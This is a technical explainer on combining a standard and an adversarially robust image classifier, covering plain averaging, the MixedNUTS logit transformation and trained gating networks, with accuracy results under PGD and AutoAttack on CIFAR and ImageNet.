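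The mixture's trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness can be adjusted, whereas IAAT and PLS each produce only one. At about 92.5% clean accuracy, the mixture had about 50% accuracy under PGD attack. It made 31% fewer errors on clean data than IAAT, while its robust accuracy was just under four percentage points lower. Replacing the standard classifier g with a more accurate ConvNeXt-T of similar size improved the trade-off further without more adversarial training.

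This comparison used PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and included only two TRADES networks between the extremes. The mixture also had an advantage in size, since it runs two networks on every image. In the MixedNUTS paper, Bai and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacking the mixtures with adapted versions of AutoAttack. They added a larger TRADES network that matched the mixture's parameter count and computation. The mixture still had the better curve, and the larger TRADES network did no better than the original. This only partly rules out size as the explanation, because Bai and colleagues left the other training settings unchanged and suspect that the schedule did not suit the larger network. A well-tuned one might do better.

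### Other robust models and datasets

The figures for the ResNet-18 pair come from one robust network, but the pattern is common. The three pairs whose clean errors were halved by mixing included a TRADES-trained WideResNet with a ConvNeXt-T as g, and two ResNet-18s with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

MixedNUTS (Bai et al.) examined a wider selection of published robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with different architectures and training losses. All of them had larger median margins for correct predictions than for incorrect ones, on both clean and attacked images. On the CIFAR datasets, the margins of incorrect predictions were tiny, which suggests that most mistakes involve a close second choice. ImageNet models had larger margins overall, probably because their remaining probability is spread over many classes instead of concentrated in one.

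These margins come from logits rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each image. Rescaling makes models with different logit scales comparable, but also slightly widens the difference between right and wrong answers. The results therefore show that the pattern is widespread, but not how large it would be in a plain average.

They also found no significant correlation between a model's robust accuracy and its margins, so the top model on a leaderboard is not necessarily the best one to mix. If one candidate is more robust and another has better margins, they recommend comparing the share of images on which each is robust with a given margin.

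*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is a larger survey that compared 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. It measured confidence as the probability of the top class, not the margin over the second. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust models were generally less confident, including when they were wrong. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, as in the ResNet-18 measurements.

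The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because some of the robust models used external training data and none of the ordinary ones did. The survey also found that robust models' confidence was generally a useful sign of error, but against an unfamiliar kind of attack it was about as poor a guide as ordinary networks' confidence, a limit that matters for mixing.

### Possible explanations

Grabinski and colleagues document the difference but don't establish its cause. The way the networks are trained suggests one. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) attribute the overconfidence of ordinary networks to their size. A large network can memorize its training data and then lower the loss further by enlarging its weights, which scales up the logits and pushes the probabilities towards 1.

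Adversarial training discourages high confidence wherever an attack can still change the answer, because cross-entropy loss is large for confident mistakes. The loss is 0.7 when the correct class has a probability of 0.5, but 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Training should therefore favour low confidence near the decision boundary while allowing high confidence far from it.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the ResNet-18 network. Bai and colleagues report that, under a ten-step PGD attack, the network correctly classifies 93.01% of its training images but only 45.55% of the test images. By the end of training, it makes so few mistakes on the training images that the penalty has little to act on.

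Another part of the difference comes from which images enter each average. The attacked images that h classifies correctly under AutoAttack are the 41% of the test set that no attack could break, and these are mostly easy images. Its clean errors are the 16% that are too hard for it even without an attack. Any classifier that is less confident on harder images would show a gap between two such groups. A comparison of the two attacks hints at this selection effect. AutoAttack breaks more images than PGD, yet the mean margin of the survivors is slightly higher (0.774 against 0.768), probably because the additional images it breaks had small margins.

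Grabinski and colleagues found that architecture also strongly affected confidence, through the choice of activation functions and of the layers that reduce image resolution. They cite earlier work showing that ReLU, the most common activation function, raises confidence whether the prediction is right or wrong.

### Calibrated ensembles under natural shift

Kumar and colleagues had already averaged a standard model with a robust one, to handle natural shifts in the data rather than attacks. For example, a classifier trained on satellite images of some countries may do badly on images of others. In this setting, a robust model is trained to avoid cues that are reliable only in the original data, so it does better on shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the original.

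Their method first calibrates each model on ordinary validation data by dividing its logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen so that the model's average confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time should give its top class an average probability of 0.9. The method then averages the two models' probabilities with equal weight. Without calibration, an overconfident model could outweigh a more reliable one. Like Bai and colleagues, they found that averaging probabilities worked somewhat better than adding logits on shifted data.

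Over 11 datasets, the average results were:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble beat both models on both kinds of data, but the mixed classifier does not beat both of its models under attack. In the ResNet-18 experiments, its accuracy under attack kept rising with α, so using h alone was the most robust choice.

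The settings affect the standard model differently. Natural shifts often remove cues without creating false ones. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model trained on black bears and sloth bears that learns to use a shaggy mane as a cue. Polar bears lack this cue, so in the idealized case the standard model favors no answer and the robust model can determine the prediction.

An attacker, by contrast, makes g almost certain of a wrong class. Kumar and colleagues studied a related case in which cues that went with one class in training go with another in the test data. They predicted from their analysis that the ensemble's accuracy would fall between the two models' accuracies, and tests on three artificially constructed shifts confirmed it. Equal weights (α = 0.5) would do even worse against an attacker, because a fully confident g can then overturn almost any answer from h. Calibrating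 g on unaltered images does not solve this, since it does not control how confident g becomes under attack.

### When the difference in confidence is small

Mixing can still work when h has low confidence. If h's median margins were 0.4 for attacked successes and 0.1 for clean errors, the useful range of α would move up to between 0.71 and 0.91. Closer medians, such as 0.5 and 0.4, would leave only the range from 0.67 to 0.71. If the clean errors had the larger median, no α could both protect the typical success and allow the typical error to be corrected.

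Some robust models come close to that situation. Grabinski and colleagues found two architectures with unusually low confidence in both right and wrong answers, whether or not they were adversarially trained. One normalizes its internal features and final-layer weights, and the other combines three ResNet-50 networks. Both were confident in their wrong answers relative to their right ones, so a mixture would have little difference in confidence to exploit. Randomized-smoothing models have a similar weakness under large perturbations.

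Even a clear difference in typical confidence may not be enough if the two distributions overlap. The robust CIFAR-100 model in the MixedNUTS experiments, a WideResNet-70-16, is more confident when right under AutoAttack than when wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues averaged its probabilities with those of a ResNet-152, but the mixture reached only 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. The robust model by itself has a clean accuracy of 75.2% on the full test set and a robust accuracy of 43.0% on 1,000 images. Averaging gained about two points of clean accuracy and lost three of robustness, although the ResNet-152 is 16 points more accurate than the robust model on clean images. With only 1,000 images, sampling error is more than one point. The same two networks do much better when a transformation reshapes the robust model's confidence before averaging,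 so their predictions alone don't explain the poor result.

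## Can the robust model's confidence be reshaped to gain more?

On the full CIFAR-100 test set, a plain average gained 3.7 points of clean accuracy over the robust classifier h, although the standard classifier g is 16 points more accurate than h. In their first paper on mixing, Bai and colleagues identified h's confidence as the main source of the gain. Their later method, MixedNUTS, therefore changes that confidence before averaging, without retraining either network. It passes h's logits through a formula with three adjustable numbers, chosen to widen the difference in confidence between h's right and wrong answers, and it reduces g's output to a single vote for its top class.

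### Reducing g to a vote

Dividing g's logits by a temperature below 1 makes g more confident, but changes almost nothing where its top probability is already close to 1. Under attack, g usually gives a wrong class a probability close to 1, while it gives lower probabilities to some of its correct answers on unaltered images. Lowering the temperature therefore raises g's confidence mainly in those correct answers, where more confidence helps.

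MixedNUTS sets g's temperature to 0, which gives its top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Bai and colleagues argue that no other rescaling of g could do better, because this one gives right and wrong answers the same margin without changing any answer. But it discards some information, because the standard ResNet-18 was less confident in its wrong answers on unaltered images than in its correct ones.

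Lowering the temperature improves measured robustness only slightly. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, at the same clean accuracy of 82.8%, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.3% at temperature 1, 41.4% at 0.5 and 41.6% at 0, a difference of three images. The practical advantages matter more. MixedNUTS needs only g's predicted class, so g can be any classifier, including a large vision-language model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. The vote also makes the mixture much easier to analyse.

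### The average becomes a threshold rule

Let *a* be the class that g votes for, *b* the class that h prefers, and $q_i$ the probability that h gives to class *i*. The mixed probability of *a* is $(1-\alpha) + \alpha q_a$, and that of any other class is $\alpha q_i$. If the two networks agree, their class wins. If they disagree, *b* is the strongest rival to *a*, and it wins when

$$\alpha q_b > (1-\alpha) + \alpha q_a$$

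Rearranging gives

$$q_b - q_a > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = \tau$$

The mixture therefore predicts g's class unless h scores its own class more than τ above g's class. The margin lemma has the same threshold, but it only establishes when no g can override h's prediction, while this rule determines the mixture's prediction on every image.

The gap $q_b - q_a$ equals h's margin if g predicts h's second-ranked class, and is larger otherwise. Suppose h gives "dog" 0.5, "truck" 0.4 and "cat" 0.1, g predicts "cat", and τ is 0.2. The margin is 0.1, but the gap between "dog" and "cat" is 0.4, which exceeds τ, so the mixture predicts "dog".

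The mixture always outputs g's class or h's class, whereas a plain average can output a third class that both networks rank second. Stretching h's confidence does not improve the trade-off by itself. If a transformation squared every gap, squaring τ as well would give the same answers. A transformation improves the trade-off only if it changes how the images rank by gap, so that more of h's clean errors have smaller gaps than its successes under attack.

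### Reshaping the robust model's logits

Temperature scaling can change that order a little, but it multiplies all of h's logits by the same number, whether h is sure or unsure. MixedNUTS uses a nonlinear transformation instead, with five steps:

1. Normalize the logits for each image by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. Add a constant *c*, which was negative for every model that Bai and colleagues fitted.
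3. Apply GELU, a function common in neural networks, which multiplies a number *x* by Φ(*x*), the cumulative normal distribution. Large positive values stay nearly the same, and negative values end up close to zero.
4. Raise the absolute value to a power *p* and restore the sign. With *p* above 1, this shrinks values below 1 and enlarges values above 1.
5. Multiply by a scale *s*.

If $z_i$ is the normalized logit for class *i*, the new logit is

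$$s \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(u_i)\,|u_i|^p \quad\text{where}\quad u_i = \mathrm{GELU}(z_i + c)$$

The softmax function then turns the new logits into probabilities, which the method averages with g's vote.

Normalization comes first because the later steps depend on where zero is. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but it would lift every class past the clamp in step 3. Normalization also changes confidence. It scales up the logits 0.9, 1 and 1.1, where all three classes are close, and scales down −2, 1 and 1.1, where one class is far behind and the other two are close. Bai and colleagues suspect that the second pattern is more common when h is wrong. If so, normalization should help.

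One way to summarize h's confidence is to subtract its median margin on clean errors from its median margin on attacked images it gets right. Normalization alone raised this difference from 0.376 to 0.481 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.525 to 0.837 on ImageNet, but lowered it from 0.534 to 0.386 on CIFAR-10. The full transformation raised it to at least 0.97 on all three datasets. For ImageNet, Bai and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation from only the top 250 classes, because the other 750 have negligible probabilities but would add noise to both.

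### A three-class example

The table shows each step for two invented pictures of a cat, with *c* = −0.5, *p* = 3 and *s* = 10. Each cell lists the values for "cat", "dog" and "truck" in that order. On the attacked picture, h correctly predicts "cat" and g predicts "dog". On the unaltered picture, h wrongly predicts "dog" and g predicts "cat".

| Step | Attacked picture, h right | Unaltered picture, h wrong |
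|---|---|---|
| Logits from h | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 3, −4 |
| *Probabilities without reshaping* | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 0.119, 0.880, 0.001 |
| Normalize | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.34, 1.02, −1.36 |
| Add *c* | 0.91, −1.21, −1.21 | −0.16, 0.52, −1.86 |
| Apply GELU | 0.75, −0.14, −0.14 | −0.07, 0.36, −0.06 |
| Raise to the power *p* | 0.421, −0.003, −0.003 | 0.000, 0.048, 0.000 |
| Multiply by *s* | 4.21, −0.03, −0.03 | 0.00, 0.48, 0.00 |
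| *Probabilities after reshaping* | 0.972, 0.014, 0.014 | 0.277, 0.446, 0.277 |

Without reshaping, h's margin is 0.68 on the attacked picture and 0.76 on the unaltered one. The mixture gets the attacked picture right only if τ is below 0.68, and corrects the mistake on the unaltered one only if τ is above 0.76, so no mixing weight gets both right. Reshaping changes the margins to 0.96 and 0.17, respectively. Any τ between those values then works, which means any α from about 0.51 to 0.85.

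The order reverses because the two sets of logits are spread differently. On the attacked picture, the logit for "cat" is higher than the other two, which are equal. On the unaltered picture, the very low logit for "truck" inflates the standard deviation, so "dog" has a smaller normalized logit, and the remaining steps remove most of what is left. The formula could not have helped if h's mistaken logits had been 0, 3 and 0, because normalization would have given "dog" the same score that "cat" has on the attacked picture, making the mistake just as confident.

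GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.17 when its input is near −0.75, then rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. In the example, this puts "truck" very slightly ahead of "cat" on the unaltered picture, although h ranked it far lower. The prediction doesn't change because "dog" still leads. The top class always stays on top if its shifted logit is positive. In practice, the transformation lowered h's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.27% to 93.25% and left it unchanged on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

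### Choosing the parameters

The goal is to get the highest clean accuracy from the mixture at a chosen level of robustness. A direct search would have to attack the whole mixture again for every candidate setting, which is too slow. Bai and colleagues make two assumptions that let them search using h alone:

- On unaltered images, g is right whenever h is right.
- The transformation never changes h's top class.

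Under the first assumption, the mixture keeps all of h's correct answers on unaltered images, so the search only needs to consider h's errors. Under the second, h keeps its own accuracy. The search then looks for the setting that leaves the fewest confident clean errors while keeping a share β of h's successes under attack above the threshold:

$$\min_{s,\,p,\,c,\,\alpha}\; \Pr\big[m \ge \tau \,\big|\, \text{clean error}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big[\underline{m} \ge \tau \,\big|\, \text{success under attack}\big] \ge \beta$$

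Here *m* is h's margin after reshaping, and $\underline{m}$ is the smallest margin a permitted perturbation can produce. By the margin lemma, g cannot overturn any success that meets the condition, so the mixture should keep at least β of h's robust accuracy. If β is 98.5%, for example, the search may sacrifice up to 1.5% of h's successes.

The proof that this search also maximizes clean accuracy further assumes that h's margin on its errors is independent of whether g is right. That is doubtful for ambiguous or mislabelled images, which could mislead both networks. Bai and colleagues suggest counting only h's errors on images that g classifies correctly, but the search would then depend on the particular g. Without this change, a user can replace g with a better model and keep the same parameters.

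The first assumption can fail too. When g is wrong and h is right by a small margin, g makes the mixed classifier wrong, and the search doesn't account for that loss. Bai and colleagues consider such images extremely rare.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Save h's normalized logits for every unaltered image that it misclassifies.
2. Attack the normalized version of h, looking for the perturbation that gives the smallest margin on each image. Save the logits for the images that h still gets right.
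3. For each combination of *s*, *p* and *c*, transform the saved logits and compute the margins. Set τ so that a share β of the attacked successes lies above it.
4. Count the clean errors with margins of at least τ.
5. Keep the combination with the lowest count and set α to $1/(1+\tau)$.

The search doesn't need a separate loop for α because the best solution never keeps more robustness than β requires. If it did, raising τ slightly would allow g to correct more errors. Eight candidate values for each of the other three parameters give 512 combinations.

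Only step 2 is slow. On a single GPU, attacking 1,000 images took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet. The algorithm saves the resulting logits, so it never repeats the attack. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, and users who want a different balance can change β and rerun it on the same logits.

The fitted mixing weights are 0.999 for CIFAR-10, 0.986 for CIFAR-100 and 0.997 for ImageNet. In a plain average, weights this high would leave g with almost no influence. Here they correspond to thresholds of about 0.001, 0.014 and 0.003. The transformation makes h's probabilities almost equal on many of the inputs h misclassifies, so those errors fall below the thresholds and g still has influence.

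### Results

For each dataset, Bai and colleagues took the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time as h and a strong standard model trained with extra data as g. They evaluated the mixtures with versions of AutoAttack adapted to the method. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack:

| Dataset | g, clean only | h alone | Plain average | MixedNUTS |
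|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 94.51% / 68.64% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 78.93% / 40.13% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 80.82% / 55.66% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

MixedNUTS beat the plain average on both measures for every dataset, so the improvement doesn't come from choosing a different point on the same trade-off. Its largest gain in clean accuracy was on CIFAR-100, where it scored 7.86 points higher than h and lost 0.87 points of robustness. That removes 32% of h's clean errors and recovers about half of the gap between h and g.

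The trade-off is less favourable on the other two datasets, where h has less clean accuracy to recover. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS gained 1.92 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.36 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, it gained 2.56 points and lost 1.06. It recovered a little over a third of the clean accuracy gap on both datasets.

MixedNUTS also had a better trade-off curve than the plain average in the comparison with TRADES on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where Bai and colleagues varied β from 0 to 1.

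In April 2026, RobustBench ranked MixedNUTS sixth for CIFAR-10, two places below the robust model it contains, and third for CIFAR-100, where its robust model ranked first. The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, so the mixture's gain in clean accuracy does not affect its rank.

The CIFAR-100 result is close to what the theory predicts. The best setting left 50.0% of h's clean errors above the threshold, where g cannot correct them. If g is right whenever h is right, g's errors all fall on images that h also misclassifies. The clean error rate is 24.78% for h and 8.62% for g, so g would be right on about 65% of h's errors. If h's margin is also unrelated to whether g is right, g should correct half of those, or about 33% of h's errors. Clean accuracy would then be 83.3%, compared with the measured 83.08%. This calculation isn't in the MixedNUTS paper, but it suggests that the assumptions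 about clean images do little harm for this pair.

It also shows how incomplete the separation is. The median margins of right and wrong answers are almost as far apart as they can be, yet g still cannot correct half of the clean errors. The threshold has to protect 98.5% of the correct answers under attack, so it depends on the least confident of them, whose margins can be small even when the medians are far apart.

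### Which parts of the transformation matter

The choice of clamp makes almost no difference to the search. Bai and colleagues compared GELU with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and with no clamp at all. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100:

| Clamp | Confident errors left, CIFAR-10 | Power *p* | Confident errors left, CIFAR-100 | Power *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
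| None | 67.1% | 9.14 | 50.4% | 10.5 |
| ReLU | 67.1% | 4.00 | 50.0% | 4.00 |
| GELU | 67.1% | 4.00 | 50.0% | 3.57 |

Without a clamp, the search selects a much higher power, which compensates by also shrinking small values towards zero. Bai and colleagues chose GELU because it works with moderate parameters. The unclamped CIFAR-100 version raises logits to the tenth power and then multiplies them by 0.000005, which makes numerical errors more likely.

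The clamp is also not enough by itself. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a mixture that applied a simple GELU to h's logits reached 77.9% clean accuracy and 40.4% robust accuracy, barely better than the plain average's 77.6% and 39.9%. MixedNUTS, with all its parameters fitted, reached 82.8% and 41.6% on the same number of images.

Many different settings give similar results. On CIFAR-100, the share of confident errors varied from about 49% to 99% over the whole grid, but the good settings formed broad regions, especially at higher powers. Settings may also carry over from one model to another, which would help when h's gradients are unavailable and a user cannot run the full attack. Three robust CIFAR-10 models had the same best scale and shift, and two of them also had the same best power.

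That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best scale (5), shift (−1.1) and power (4) for the main CIFAR-10 model all lie at the edge of the range that Bai and colleagues searched. The models may agree partly because the same range limited all of their settings, and a better setting may exist outside it. Since the results change so gradually across the grid, a wider search would probably improve them only slightly.

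Tuning MixedNUTS fits only four numbers, so overfitting is unlikely. After tuning on 1,000 images, MixedNUTS did about as well on the rest of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets as on the tuning images. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 60.8% on the 1,000 tuning images and 57.9% on the 4,000 others, a difference that could be due to chance at these sample sizes.

Bai and colleagues also tuned the CIFAR-100 mixture on smaller samples and tested each version on 1,000 images:

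| Images used for tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.8% | 41.6% |
| 300 | 83.0% | 41.5% |
| 100 | 85.1% | 39.5% |

The version tuned on 100 images gives up too much robustness. Since h withstands attack on about 43% of images, or around 43 in this sample, the 1.5% of these successes that the search may sacrifice is less than one image. One or two unusual images can therefore determine the threshold.

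### Does the mixture keep as much robustness as intended?

Bai and colleagues set β to 98.5% for the CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet. Dividing the mixture's robust accuracy by h's gives the share that it actually kept. The MixedNUTS paper doesn't make this comparison, but its published figures are enough to calculate it:

| Dataset | Target β | Share kept | Shortfall in test images |
|---|---|---|---|
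| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 98.1% | 29 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 23 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 99.0% | 98.2% | 23 of 5,000 |

All three mixtures miss their targets by less than one percentage point, which hardly affects their usefulness. But β is supposed to be a minimum, and the mixture should often exceed it, because the answer for an image below the threshold changes only if g also favors a wrong class that is close enough to h's first choice. The fact that all three fall short therefore suggests that something in the procedure is too optimistic.

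Sampling error could account for part of the shortfalls. For CIFAR-100, the robust model correctly classifies about 430 of the 1,000 tuning images under attack, and the six or so smallest margins among them determine the threshold. That number is about eleven for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. With so few images, chance would typically move the share kept by 0.4 to 0.6 points up or down. Either CIFAR shortfall could easily be due to chance, while the ImageNet shortfall is about twice the typical error.

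The approximations, by contrast, all err in the same direction. The search relies on an attack that may not find the smallest margin, and for this step Bai and colleagues left out two of AutoAttack's four components. They also attacked the normalized version of h instead of the transformed version that the mixture uses. The two versions almost always predict the same class for an image, but a perturbation that minimizes one's margin may not minimize the other's.

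Bai and colleagues tested this last approximation on CIFAR-100 by attacking the transformed model directly. With the new perturbations, the threshold needed to protect 98.5% of the successes was lower, and the share of clean errors above it rose from 50.0% to 66.7%. A mixture that met the target against these perturbations, using the same *s*, *p* and *c*, could correct only a third of h's clean errors instead of half. By the same rough calculation, its clean accuracy would be about 80.6% instead of 83.3%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the search works despite the mismatch. That is reasonable because many other settings were much worse, but the mismatch is large enough to explain the missing robustness.

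Results on the tuning images also suggest that the approximations are responsible. On 1,000 images, h alone had a robust accuracy of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.0% on CIFAR-100. The mixtures scored 69.2% and 41.6% on the images used to tune them, or about 97% of h's accuracy in both cases. If these are the same images, sampling cannot explain the shortfall, because the search chose the threshold to keep 98.5% of the successes in that sample. But they may not be the same images. On ImageNet, the mixture scored 60.8% on its tuning images and h scored 57.5% on its 1,000, which is hard to explain unless the two sets differ.

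A user who needs β to be a firm minimum could attack the transformed model after the first search, raise α to match the new margins, and accept the lower clean accuracy.

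## Can a trained gate decide how far to trust each model?

The plain average and MixedNUTS apply the same mixing weight α to every image. In their earlier adaptive-smoothing paper, Bai and colleagues instead trained a small additional network, the gate, to set α for each image. The mixture could then rely mostly on the standard classifier g for ordinary images and on the robust classifier h for attacked ones. But the gate is also a neural network, and an attacker who fools it can shift weight to g on images that g gets wrong.

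### Why the best weight varies

On an unaltered image, g is more likely to be right than h. If an attacker has perturbed the image to fool g, h is the better choice. If the attacker targeted only h, g is the better choice, because a perturbation that fools h often doesn't fool g.

Bai and colleagues looked for the value of α at which the better classifier switches from one to the other. They used 20-step PGD to attack mixtures of two ResNet-18 networks at many values of α, then tested g and h separately on the perturbed images. The robust classifier h did better on images from attacks on mixtures with α up to 0.9967, and g did better only above that value.

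The change probably comes so late because g is worth attacking even when its share is small. Suppose α is 0.95 and the attack has cut h's probability for the correct class to 0.05. If g still gives that class a probability of 1, it contributes 0.05 to the average, about as much as h does. Fooling g can then help the attack about as much as lowering h's probability further. At α = 0.9967, g can contribute at most 0.0033, so fooling it helps little. An attacker who knows that the mixture contains g will usually attack both networks, and h is then the safer choice.

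### A perfect gate exists in theory

Bai and colleagues proved that some gate would make the mixture at least as accurate as the better of its two networks, on unaltered images and under attack. The theorem assumes that no point lies within the perturbation limit ε of two images from different classes. Every permitted perturbed image *x′* then has a single correct class, and the proof uses this gate:

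$$\alpha(x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \text{ classifies } x' \text{ correctly} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this gate, the mixture is right whenever g or h is right, so it has at least the clean accuracy of g and the robust accuracy of h. Knowing the gate does not help an attacker, who must still find one perturbation that fools both networks.

However, computing this gate requires knowing whether g is right, and therefore knowing the correct class, which would make a classifier unnecessary. The theorem's assumption is also strong enough to guarantee that a perfect classifier exists, namely one that assigns every point within ε of an image to that image's class. The theorem therefore shows that the mixture's structure allows it to combine g's accuracy with h's robustness, but it gives no method for finding such a gate and no evidence that a network can learn one.

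A useful gate can be less precise than the one in the proof. A fixed α already improves the trade-off, so a learned gate only has to raise or lower α for roughly the right inputs.

### How the gate works

Bai and colleagues adapted the gate from an attack detector by Metzen and colleagues, which uses one classifier's internal features to estimate whether someone has tampered with the image. Their version is a modified ResNet-18 that takes features from the first convolutional layer and a deeper layer of both g and h. Using two depths is a precaution against attacks that make an image's features at one layer resemble those of a different image. A sigmoid function turns the gate's output into α, a number between 0 and 1.

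During training, g and h stay frozen and only the gate's weights change. The training set contains unaltered and attacked images, and the loss combines two quantities:

$$L = c_1 L_{\text{mix}} + c_2 L_{\text{gate}} + c_3 L_{\text{mix}} L_{\text{gate}}$$

$L_{\text{mix}}$ is the cross-entropy of the mixed classifier. $L_{\text{gate}}$ is −log α when the target for α is 1 and −log(1−α) when the target is 0. The target depends on whether and how the image was attacked.

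Neither $L_{\text{mix}}$ nor $L_{\text{gate}}$ is enough alone. The robust classifier h gets almost all of its training images right even under attack, so an attack aimed at h leaves both networks with a low loss on those images. $L_{\text{mix}}$ then doesn't push the gate toward g, although g would be the better choice on a similar test image. $L_{\text{gate}}$ does, but it weights every image equally, including those that both networks classify correctly at any α.

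The product term gives more weight to images where the mixture assigns the correct class a low probability. If that probability is 0.98, $L_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.02, and a poor choice of α barely increases the product. If it is 0.05, $L_{\text{mix}}$ is 3.0, and the same poor choice counts 150 times as much.

Bai and colleagues compared twelve settings of the three constants on CIFAR-10. They shifted each gate's output until the mixture had 90% clean accuracy, then measured its accuracy under a white-box PGD attack. The results ranged from 52.8% to 55.1%, and the best setting used no separate $L_{\text{mix}}$ term ($c_1 = 0$, $c_2 = 1.5$, $c_3 = 0.2$). Making the gate's output more decisive raised the best result to 55.7%. A constant α reached 52.6% at the same clean accuracy, so the gate added about three points at most, and most of the mixture's advantage over h came from averaging the two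 models.

### Results under four attacks

Bai and colleagues tested the gate under four attacks, of which the later ones are generally harder to withstand:

- In the gray-box PGD attack, the attacker can compute gradients through g and h but not through the gate.
- White-box PGD also uses the gate's gradients, so the attack can look for perturbations that lower α.
- The AutoAttack test runs all four of its attacks, with gradients through the whole mixture.
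- An adaptive version of AutoAttack adds a term to the loss that explicitly rewards lowering α.

They trained a separate gate on each of the first three attacks. To save time, they trained the third gate only on AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD components, with random perturbation limits and numbers of steps. They also added a randomly weighted term to the training attacks' objective to favor lower α.

On CIFAR-10, g was a ResNet-18 with 95.28% clean accuracy and h was a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10. On CIFAR-100, g was a ResNet-152 with 91.38% clean accuracy and h was a WideResNet-70-16 that was older and less robust than the one in the MixedNUTS experiments.

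| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | Gray-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | h alone | 84.92% | – | – | 53.09% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Gate trained on gray-box PGD | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gate trained on white-box PGD | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gate trained on AutoAttack | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |
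| CIFAR-100 | h alone | 69.17% | – | – | 36.98% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Gate trained on gray-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gate trained on white-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gate trained on AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

The first CIFAR-100 gate was trained on gray-box PGD. Under that attack, its mixture kept 40.04% accuracy, close to the 40.86% of h alone under PGD, and its clean accuracy was almost 15 points higher than h's. Accuracy fell to 30.59% when the attacker could use the gate's gradients, and to 23.54% under AutoAttack. h alone loses only about four points when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack, so most of the mixture's loss comes from combining h with g through a gate that the stronger attack can mislead.

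Training on stronger attacks recovered much of the lost robustness. With the CIFAR-100 gate trained on AutoAttack, clean accuracy was about three points lower than with the first gate, but accuracy under AutoAttack was more than nine points higher. Out of 10,000 images, this mixture correctly classified 1,173 more than h when the images were unaltered and 404 fewer under AutoAttack.

The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10, where the best gate raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points over h but lowered robust accuracy by 10.4 points, from 53.09% to 42.66%. One reason is that h misclassified only 15% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 31% on CIFAR-100, so g had fewer mistakes to correct.

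Adding a term to AutoAttack that rewards a lower α reduced the accuracy of the AutoAttack-trained mixtures by only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.14 on CIFAR-100. Ordinary AutoAttack already follows gradients through the gate, so it can lower α whenever that helps change the answer, and these gates had been trained on similar attacks. The extra term can also make the attack less effective at causing errors. The first CIFAR-100 gate did slightly better against this adaptive version than against ordinary AutoAttack.

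These results are weak evidence of how well a gate handles unfamiliar attacks. The gate trained on AutoAttack had no FAB or Square Attack examples in its training data, but those two attacks rarely break images that Auto-PGD has not already broken. Better evidence comes from testing the two PGD-trained gates against AutoAttack, where both lost a great deal of accuracy.

### The strongest base models

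For their main results, Bai and colleagues used a ResNet-152 as g and robust models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard as h. On CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for h alone. The mixture made 29% fewer errors than h on clean data and kept 96% of its AutoAttack accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack. The same two networks also appear in the MixedNUTS experiments, which allows a comparison with methods that use no gate:

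| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| h alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| Plain average | 78.93% | 40.13% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Mixture with a gate | 85.21% | 38.72% |

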